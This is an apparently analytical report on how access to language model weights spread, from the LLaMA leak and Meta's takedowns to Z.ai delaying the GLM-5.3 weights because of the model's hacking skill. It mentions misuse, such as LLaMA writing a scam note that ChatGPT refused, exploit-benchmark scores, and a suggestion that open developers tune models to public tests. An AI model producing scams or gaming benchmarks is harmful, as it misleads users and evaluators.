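The speed of the leak suggests that a 0.1% risk per holder was too low an estimate for LLaMA. Meta had approved about 56 organisations a week for OPT-175B. At that pace, a 0.1% risk per holder would have given only about a 5% chance of a leak in the first week, and an even chance would have required a risk of about 1.2%. Meta may have approved people faster for LLaMA, and one leak is very little evidence for estimating a probability. But a higher risk is plausible, because ChatGPT had drawn public attention to language models since the release of OPT-175B, and far more people had the hardware to run the smaller LLaMA models.

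### Takedowns and a letter from the Senate

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its way of releasing models still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

Meta also asked websites to remove copies. In the Hugging Face post *Report*, osanseviero passed on Meta's claim that one page was an unauthorised distribution and invited both sides to comment in public. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's download project. The firm alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the project were also infringing, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, but hosting companies often comply with such notices without waiting for a court to decide.

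These measures made LLaMA harder to find on the best-known websites, but could not retrieve the copies people already had or stop the torrent. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. The non-commercial licence still kept honest companies from building products on the leaked model, but the restrictions had less effect on the people Meta most wanted to exclude.

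US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, which is the N missing from the leak calculation, and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own computers, which would have let researchers study the model without taking a copy.

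The senators acknowledged that having the full weights lets outsiders do research that they cannot do through a closed service. They mainly complained that Meta had published little about the risks and had done little to stop the model from helping criminals. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote the note. This comparison describes LLaMA fairly but is weak evidence of new danger. Meta had trained LLaMA only to predict text, not to refuse requests, and the same was true of BLOOM and YaLM-100B, which anyone could already download. The senators' point about predictability is stronger, because Meta knew that each recipient would have a complete copy.

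Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Experts VentureBeat interviewed saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

### What people built with LLaMA

Developers quickly adapted LLaMA into chatbots. One team made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. According to *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality in a preliminary test. GPT-4, another language model, judged the test, so the figure is a rough indication at best. Researchers at Stanford made a similar chatbot, Alpaca, but took their public demonstration down soon after launch. The senators' letter mentions Alpaca's incorrect and troubling answers, and the headline it cites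 also gives rising costs as a reason for the takedown.

These projects are poor evidence of what the leak changed, because university researchers were eligible to apply for LLaMA and could have built the same chatbots anyway. The senators' letter reports a clearer case, in which people used the leaked model to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, a dating service. Meta would have been very unlikely to approve these people for access.

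### Public copies of GLM-130B and OPT-175B

GLM-130B never had a leak on this scale, but a copy of its weights did become public. On 18 April 2023, eight and a half months after the original release, ianZzzzzz (2023) opened a Hugging Face page, *GLM-130B-quant-int4-4gpu*, for the model's weights in four-bit form. When another user, suizhuluoqi, asked for instructions in *how to use it*, the uploader explained that the page held only the result of quantizing the model for four GPUs. Users still needed the developers' code, which was already public. The four-bit version fitted on four gaming cards, so people who downloaded it avoided both the form and part of the hardware cost.

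The files were still there in January 2025. ianZzzzzz does not mention permission from the GLM-130B team. The licence lets recipients use the weights but not sublicense them, so the copy was probably unauthorised unless the uploader had a separate agreement. The team may not have noticed the page or may not have cared, since by then it was promoting newer models that anyone could download.

OPT-175B has a similar history. In 2022 Cottier searched for a leaked copy and found none, but was only 60% confident that none existed. The upload dates in Neko-Institute-of-Science's *OPT-175B-NumPy* show that a user had posted the full model by October 2023 at the latest. The page includes a copy of Meta's licence, which allows recipients to "distribute" the model for non-commercial research. This gives the uploader a better defence than GLM-130B's licence would, so the upload is a documented public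 copy but not clearly a leak.

Neither copy attracted much attention. The GLM-130B page had 12 "likes" in January 2025, and the OPT-175B page had six in late 2024. LLaMA was better than either model and far easier to run, so there was little reason to want these copies by the time they appeared. The restrictions on GLM-130B and OPT-175B seem to have lasted longer than LLaMA's mainly because fewer people had a motive to break them. GLM-130B's form was, if anything, easier to pass than LLaMA's.

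### The first lawful download better than GPT-3

The leak does not contradict Cottier's claim, because the claim is about what anyone could lawfully download. The table compares the main candidates of 2023 by his two criteria.

| Model | Released | Compared with GPT-3 | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February | Clearly better | On application, for non-commercial research |
| ChatGLM-6B | March | Not better overall | Downloadable, separate model licence |
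| Falcon-40B | May | Very probably better | Downloadable, soon under a permissive licence |
| Llama 2 70B | July | Clearly better | Short form, commercial use allowed with limits |
| Mistral 7B | September | Better on most tests | Downloadable, permissive licence |

Falcon-40B was probably the first to meet both criteria. In late May, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, put it on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Its first licence required royalties from larger commercial users, but within about a week the institute replaced it with Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that Yandex had used for YaLM-100B.

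The evidence that Falcon-40B beat GPT-3 is partly indirect. The institute trained it on a trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10²³ operations for a model of its size. That is less than GPT-3 took, but close to the 2.7 × 10²³ for LLaMA-33B, which beat GPT-3 on all seven common-sense tests above. Hugging Face's leaderboard also briefly ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B. A model at that level would be clearly better than the original GPT-3, even if its exact rank was disputed.

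Llama 2 is the more familiar answer, and it was clearly capable. Meta reported that the largest version scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), another survey, describes it as an open-source platform for research and commercial use. But people still had to request the weights and accept Meta's licence, which excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Almost anyone could get the model, not just researchers, but it was not strictly "immediately available for download by anyone", for the same reason that GLM-130B was not.

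If Falcon-40B is excluded because the evidence is indirect, and Llama 2 because of the form, the next candidate is Mistral 7B, released in September under a permissive license. The survey *Large Language Models* reports that Mistral 7B beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test in the comparison. The first LLaMA of that size had already beaten GPT-3 on most tests, so Mistral 7B very probably outperformed GPT-3 as well, at about a twenty-fifth of its size.

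The best date is therefore late May 2023, three years after OpenAI described GPT-3. Cottier was right about November 2022, but the situation he described lasted only six more months.

### Zhipu's licences from ChatGLM-6B to GLM-5.2

Zhipu and the Tsinghua researchers stopped relying on an application form even before this. On 14 March 2023, eleven days after the LLaMA leak, they released ChatGLM-6B for anyone to download, and it had two million downloads by late May. According to Dong's slides, it was trained on a trillion tokens of text, which implies about 3.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's total. In four-bit form it needed six gigabytes of GPU memory, and zai-org's *chatglm-6b-int4* lists the files at 3.9 gigabytes.

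In 2023 the developers released only their small chatbot, ChatGLM-6B, for download and kept the one based on GLM-130B as a hosted service. In June, Zeng and colleagues announced an improved small model, ChatGLM2-6B, which could handle dialogues eight times as long as its predecessor could on the same six-gigabyte GPU.

ChatGLM-6B still had separate licences for its code and weights, as GLM-130B had. By 2024, Zhipu let anyone download the weights of GLM-4-9B and asked only commercial users to register.

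The company dropped this condition too in 2025. In April it released a 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. In July, by then calling itself Z.ai, it released its leading model, GLM-4.5, on the same terms. Competition probably influenced this decision. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January, and users have little reason to register for a model when they can get a comparable one without doing so.

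Z.ai kept releasing permissively licensed weights in 2026, up to GLM-5.2, then held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks on safety grounds. Other people now openly publish modified copies, which was legally doubtful with GLM-130B. For example, taurusduan's *GLM-5.2-W4A16* is a four-bit version of GLM-5.2 with instructions for running it.

Hardware remains a barrier. Anyone may download GLM-5.2, but few people own a machine that can run it at a useful speed. The model has 753 billion parameters, according to *Mount GLM-5.2 Locally Without Downloading*, a user's guide on Hugging Face. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 377 gigabytes, more than the 260 gigabytes that GLM-130B takes up uncompressed. GLM-5.2 is sparse, so it uses only some of its parameters at a time, but a machine must still store all of them.

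### What a "gated" page requires

Some developers still require a form before people can download their weights, usually through Hugging Face's gating feature. Anyone can read about the model on a gated page, but to download the files they must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. The developer can also add terms to accept and questions to answer, such as the visitor's employer or intended use. After approval, anyone who downloads the files with a program instead of a browser also needs an access token, a code that identifies their account.

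Hugging Face approves access requests automatically by default, so most of the process takes a minute or two. GLM-130B's form was probably closer to this than to Meta's manual screening in 2022.

Gating on Hugging Face is also optional for each page. The smaller OPT models by Zhang and colleagues have no gate, so users can download them without using a token or clicking to accept the licence. If a recipient posts a converted copy on a new page, the original gate does not carry over. The developer has to find the copy and ask Hugging Face to remove it, as Meta did with LLaMA.

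## What did restricted access do to the spread of capabilities?

Keeping GPT-3's weights private delayed outside researchers' access to a similar model by about two years. It did little to hold back the leading laboratories, which soon trained better models. Requiring applications for OPT-175B and GLM-130B made much less difference, because people who couldn't get those models could download BLOOM, and developers had already published most of what others needed to know to build such a model.

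### Four routes from one developer to another

In the study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier describes four routes by which a model, or the knowledge behind it, can spread.

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The developer makes a model, dataset, program or method public | BigScience puts BLOOM's weights online |
| Replication | Another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and scores within 2% of the original | Meta copies GPT-3 with OPT-175B |
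| Incremental research | A developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model | DeepMind trains Gopher |
| Multiple discovery | Two developers reach the same result independently | No clear case among the models Cottier studied |

Before May 2022, a developer that wanted the weights of a GPT-3-like model had to train one itself. Seven companies and partnerships trained nine such models. Cottier classifies all nine as incremental research because their developers adapted GPT-3's methods instead of copying the model. None of the developers gave outsiders wide access to the weights.

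OPT-175B made open publication the main route by which capabilities spread. Cottier counted 73 people on the core teams behind the models he studied, and he was more than 80% confident that Meta had sent the weights to more people than that by November 2022. He was almost certainly right, since Meta had approved 668 organisations by July. But "open publication" describes the release loosely, because Meta chose who received the weights. Cottier's scheme, like Stanford's HELM tests, has no separate category for access by application.

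Cottier counted OPT-175B as the only successful deliberate copy of GPT-3. He later had doubts about its quality, so it is uncertain whether anyone had fully replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022.

Cottier thought multiple discovery played little part because OpenAI was well ahead. He estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, by averaging three guesses. The trend in average training compute pointed to a date 25 months after the real one. Allowing for the largest models running ahead of the average cut this to two months. A researcher's remark suggested about 12 months. Cottier gave these guesses weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

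0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 10.9 months

Most of the total comes from the 25-month figure, which Cottier himself thought was probably too late. Without it, the average falls to about five months.

Cottier left out leaks and theft because they did not seem to have mattered so far, but the LLaMA leak made that reasoning out of date within three months.

### The cost of building a model and the cost of obtaining one

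Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta spent on computing for their models. The ranges in brackets are the ones he was 90% confident in.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

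Copying GPT-3 two years later therefore cost roughly an eighth as much as creating it. Part of the saving came from better chips, since the A100s Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s. Meta also benefited from published methods and free software.

Even at the lower price, few organisations could have copied GPT-3. Cottier thought that a developer with about $2 million for computing could do it only if its staff and machines matched those of the top three to seven laboratories, because it could afford very few mistakes. With about $10 million, a developer would have needed only about four people with two years' experience between them. Money for computing was the main obstacle. In Cottier's model of an average project, computing cost 16 times as much as salaries.

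Someone who downloaded BLOOM avoided all of this. At Cottier's estimate of $240 a day for a rented server, Meta's $6 million would have paid to run BLOOM for about 68 years.

Generating text with downloaded weights was not always cheaper than using an API. Cottier compares $240 for 150 million words from BLOOM with $4,000 for the same amount through OpenAI's API, but the comparison holds only if the server processes many requests at once. At the speed the GLM-130B engineer got, $240 would produce about 1.5 million words, which would have cost $40 through OpenAI.

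### How many people could run it?

Cottier estimated that 5,000 people had the skills to run BLOOM on a rented server, with a 90% range of 100 to 45,000. The central figure is for people as able as a computer science graduate in the top 1%, with one course on language processing and three months to work on the problem. Cottier said he chose this standard only because it seemed plausible. The calculation includes two guesses of 1%, and changing either to 10% would raise the estimate to about 50,000.

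The limits of the range are also weakly supported. Cottier based the lower limit on the 73 infrastructure engineers he had counted in his case studies, and he got the upper limit by tripling BLOOM's 15,000 downloads in a recent month. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people could run a model, because one person can download it several times and most people who could run it had no reason to download it.

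The estimate was probably too low. A reader of the study reported getting Meta's Galactica to run in about five hours for $10. Cottier replied that he had started with a higher number and lowered it after someone at an AI laboratory, who was not a machine-learning practitioner, objected. He conceded that running BLOOM might be almost "plug-and-play" on a suitable machine. He also thought that far fewer people, between 10 and 1,000, would ever bother, because most would find an API easier.

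### Leading laboratories gained little from the weights

By the time Meta released OPT-175B, DeepMind had Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google had PaLM. All three were better than GPT-3, so these laboratories had little to learn from a copy of it. Cottier thought that even a much earlier release would have helped them little, because how fast they could train new models depended on computing power and skilled staff.

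According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers in 2020, but lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that making them larger brought predictable gains. OpenAI gave them this insight by publishing its papers, and enthusiasm grew when people with access to the API posted examples of GPT-3's output on Twitter. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

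The range is wide because there is little evidence. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". If the guess is roughly right, OpenAI helped its strongest competitors more by describing GPT-3 than it would have by releasing the weights.

### Everyone else gained much more

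OPT-175B and BLOOM were the first models of this size that universities, small companies and independent researchers could examine and alter. Cottier expected wide access to the two models to at least double the amount of research that depends on such access, though not necessarily the amount of good research.

Cottier expected a much smaller effect on the best results anyone could get. He guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM together brought forward progress on applied tasks by half a month, with a range of zero to two months. Such progress comes from finding better prompts or fine-tuning a model for a particular job, and it goes faster when more people can try. He thought the effect was small because researchers could already do much of this work through APIs, and because other developers soon released similar models, including GLM-130B.

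These two estimates are compatible because the first concerns how many people could take part and the second how quickly the best of them advanced. Neither is based on a measurement. The half-month figure may also be too low for models that people can run cheaply, since developers adapted the smaller LLaMA models within weeks.

GLM-130B's application form can't have held back much research in English, since BLOOM was available and approval was probably easy to get. The form may have mattered more for work in Chinese, one of GLM-130B's main strengths, although many Chinese universities and companies did apply.

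### Data, code and methods

A developer that withholds its weights can still help others build a similar model. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. One group publishes a dataset, another releases training software and a third describes settings that work, until another developer has everything it needs to build a model it could not have built alone.

Before training a model, developers must choose settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step, and bad choices can ruin an expensive run. OpenAI published its settings for GPT-3. Cottier estimated that this saved anyone copying the model about 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000, with a range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings as a guide for GPT-NeoX-20B because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier thought this shortened the project, but gave the saving as two weeks in one part of the study and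 a month in another.

Training code was harder to find. OpenAI did not release the software it had used for GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that this delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by two weeks. Nvidia's Megatron code later supplied much of what was missing, and the developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used it. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 told Shevlane that, with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same.

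By Cottier's estimate, EleutherAI lost about another four weeks because no large enough dataset was available. The group had no computers of its own, but its volunteers built a dataset, the Pile, and published it. Meta then trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, and the GLM-130B team used it too.

GLM-130B's form therefore restricted only one of the things the team had to share, since its paper and code were open to everyone.

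Since then, developers of open-weight models have shared less of their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Users can run and adapt these models, but they learn less about how to build one than they could from GPT-NeoX-20B.

### Cottier's forecasts, four years later

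In late 2022 Cottier made several predictions about access to language models. The table compares them with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction | Confidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google, DeepMind and OpenAI will publish less on average | 70% | Mostly right |
| Google will release fewer of its best language models | 65% | Right |
| For five years, some developer will stay within a year of the best models and release its own on purpose | 70% | Right since 2025, but doubtful before |
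| Even the largest use of a GPT-3-like model will probably cost less than developing it | 95% | Withdrawn in February 2023 |

In 2020, anyone could work out GPT-3's training compute from its paper. Epoch AI's table of models now lists the training compute of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as unknown, though it gives estimates for many open-weight models. Google released T5's weights in 2019 but now offers its leading Gemini models only as a service.

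Both companies still release the weights of weaker models, such as Google's smaller Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out on 5 August 2025. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch's index and is available only through OpenAI. Cottier had also made a stricter forecast, that the top three would be more closed than in 2022 in every future year. The release of gpt-oss-120b makes that forecast harder to defend.

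Cottier expected the push for openness by Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI to continue until at least late 2027. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists important open-weight releases in every year since 2023, from LLaMA to GLM-5.3.

Cottier's condition that an open developer stay within a year of the frontier was harder to meet. He later joined Epoch AI, measured the gap in 2024, and told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, longer than Cottier's limit.

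The companies involved have also changed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Meta backing away from open releases after its chief executive argued for them in 2024, and Alibaba leaning towards closed ones. Baidu, by contrast, released ERNIE 4.5's weights, citing DeepSeek's example. Cottier's forecast holds because new companies took Meta's place. He also thought this source of models would probably shrink substantially after five years, perhaps because even developers who favoured openness would come to think it too dangerous.

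Cottier estimated that the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about $2.6 million in computing, a fifth of the $13 million needed to develop one. He based this mainly on two hypothetical uses. Producing as much text as 1% of Twitter's output for a year would cost $160,000, and helping a million programmers for a year would cost $2 million. He gave a 5% chance that the largest uses would cost more than 68% of the development cost.

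In February 2023 he wrote that he had greatly underestimated how widely companies would use these models, and that running the most successful ones takes much more computing than developing them. Facebook, for example, used about 70% of its AI power capacity to run models and 30% to experiment with and train them. These figures cover all of Facebook's AI, not just language models, so they support the correction only indirectly. Epoch AI reports that AI laboratories now spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, which suggests that the balance between running and developing models depends on whether one counts only the work on a single model or all of a company's research.

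Cottier kept his conclusion that governments and laboratories should concentrate on who can develop models. A developer must pay for training before it has a model to use, while someone with the weights can start with one rented server and expand later. Cost is therefore likely to limit the number of developers, but it does little to limit what people do with weights they already have.

### How far behind are open-weight models now?

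The best open-weight models are roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones on general tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, then a lag of four months for January to May 2026. Much of the drop from Cottier's 2024 estimate of "about one year" comes from a change of method, because the three-month average covers the same period.

Epoch's newer method combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for chance, Epoch repeatedly resamples the test results and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag for early 2026 grows from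 four months to six.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts back to the first public closed model with at least the same score. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so it is smallest when measured on release day.

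The same difference in counting helps explain why estimates of Llama 3.1 405B's lag behind closed models differ so much. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days, while Epoch's 2024 report puts it at 16 months. Epoch counted from the release of GPT-4 to the first open model that matched it. Raschka counted from the first closed model as good as Llama 3.1, and Llama 3.1 may have been well above GPT-4's original level. Raschka's chart also starts in May 2024, about 71 days before Llama 3.1 came out, so the true lag could be longer.

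| Date of measurement | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cottier at Epoch AI | General ability | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Index of many tests, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Index of many tests, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Another index of many tests | 3 months |

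Mozilla's figure can also be expressed as a difference in ability. It used data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task would take a person if a model can complete it half the time. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for hacking skills.

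All these figures probably understate the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. The comparisons also leave out models that closed laboratories have trained but not released.

### Learning from a model without its weights

Open-weight developers stay this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

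Companies that are behind can make up part of the difference by copying ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. But a company that copies an idea still has to get it working and then train a new model, while the leaders keep improving their own. The leaders can also copy ideas from open models.

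Capabilities can also spread through distillation, which means training a weaker model on many answers written by a stronger one. This requires only hosted access to the stronger model. Vicuna's developers did something similar with ChatGPT conversations in 2023. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion have been enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model.

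The results of distillation depend on the size of the student model. When trained on R1's answers, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 94.3% on a mathematics test and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 83.9%, compared with 97.3% for R1. On a test of graduate-level science, the smaller version scored 33.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't remove it.

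Distillation, which is not among Cottier's four routes, weakens the case for hosted access as a way to contain a model's abilities. Even if a company keeps its weights secret, rivals can train their own models on the answers it sells. The company can limit this by watching for suspicious customers or by offering its best models to only a few customers.

### The worldwide use of Chinese open weights

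Chinese developers released none of their GPT-3-sized models for unrestricted download in 2022, but they now lead in open weights. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December 2026, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counting closed models as well, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four months.

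Users have widely adopted Alibaba's Qwen models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives (versions that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise altered) on Hugging Face, making it the largest such family there.

Luong argues that the people who use a model also improve it, which attracts more users. The number of derivatives is only rough evidence of this. Anyone can upload a compressed copy that nobody else runs, and a company that uses Qwen inside its products may upload nothing.

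Traffic data have the opposite weakness. Many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models, are Chinese. But Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's traffic is a misleading measure of the whole market, since most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through OpenRouter.

Open models attract users partly because they cost less. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. Many users do not need the extra points, and some cannot use a hosted model at all. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

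Most of this use is of models from a few developers. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many more companies compete in open models than in closed ones, but adoption is "brutally concentrated". Publishing weights lets anyone use a model, but most users choose among the few near the frontier, and only developers with a great deal of computing power can produce those models.

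## Can holding back weights for a time reduce misuse?

A delay can reduce misuse if defenders use the time to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which was probably too short for many repairs. Defenders likely gained more from the preceding four months, when Anthropic offered a model with broadly similar abilities only to approved organisations.

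### The argument for a head start

Programs contain mistakes, called vulnerabilities, that let outsiders read data or take control of a machine. A model good at finding vulnerabilities helps both criminals and software makers, but a software maker can repair a vulnerability for all its customers. If the maker gets the model first and works quickly, it can repair many vulnerabilities before criminals can use the model to look for them.

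OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). He thought AI was becoming so good at finding unknown flaws that organisations had to scan their own systems with it before attackers did.

Delaying the release of weights helps most when there is something specific to repair. A few weeks' notice would do little against telephone fraud or political propaganda, for example.

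Even in computer security, holding back weights for a time reduces misuse only under certain conditions. Before the weights come out, defenders must find the flaws that attackers would find, software makers must fix them, and users must install the fixes. The organisations with early access must not misuse the model or leak what they discover. Attackers must also lack an equally good model, because otherwise the delay only inconveniences honest users.

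Releasing a fix can expose the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase as AI shortened the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. A head start therefore protects people who update promptly much better than those who don't.

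### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks. The company had made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its size or design. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

Z.ai developed this ability partly on purpose. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, concludes that Z.ai wanted a model that could discover flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

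Z.ai said in its announcement that these abilities would help defenders but also "create clear dual-use risks". Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would use the two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. The safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make the model refuse malicious tasks.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. Western developers had already done so, for example when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages.

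Organisations applied to become early partners through a Google form, as people had for GLM-130B. A demonstration copy on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, invites organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology. Z.ai's announcement said that partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 "in controlled settings", so they probably got hosted access instead of the weights, unlike GLM-130B's applicants.

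According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from launch day without waiting for the weights. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users, so an attacker with a subscription still had to get past the company's filters and risked losing the account.

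Some defenders had started well before 14 August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security groups among those that had tested the model. Together with Z.ai, they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, while Axios describes a similar number as high or critical, so it is unclear how many repairs were urgent.

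The flaws were in products such as Android, Windows and macOS, but all the testers ChinaTechNews names are Chinese. Fixing the flaws therefore depended on these testers reporting them to American companies, and on those companies acting on the reports.

### Was an equal model already public?

Z.ai's model card compares GLM-5.3 with other models on several security tests. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can find and confirm known vulnerabilities in source code. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks.

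| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in 2 hours, out of 869) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in 6 hours, out of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

The model card attributes the 83.8 and 78.0 to Anthropic's Fable 5, while Reuters attributes them to Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. The ExploitGym figures in the last column are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

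Attackers already had models nearly as good as GLM-5.3 at finding flaws. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, was less than five points behind it on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 was much better at building attacks than any other open-weight model in the comparison, though still well behind the best closed ones. Holding back its weights could therefore deny attackers a new capability, but mostly for building attacks after they have found a flaw.

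A joint test by the American and British AI institutes in July supports this. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. This is the most serious result, and it lets an attacker run any code they choose. The best closed models averaged 20 such results with their safeguards off.

The delay was somewhat less effective because GLM-5.2's weights were already public. Z.ai had produced all of GLM-5.3's gains through further training, so another developer could in principle have started from the same weights and tried to achieve similar gains. That would have taken expertise, computing power and a large collection of training tasks, so it was realistic for a well-funded organisation but not for most criminals.

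### The licence

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Zixuan Li of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Anyone could then download the model, fine-tune it and use it commercially, with one exception for very large companies.

The exception is the main difference from the MIT licence that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. Cornelißen (2026), in a German article also titled *GLM-5.3*, writes that it applies to companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. These companies must pass a security review before any commercial use of GLM-5.3, and Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Li described a narrower rule, under which they need the review only if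 they plan to offer GLM-5.3 to outsiders as a service.

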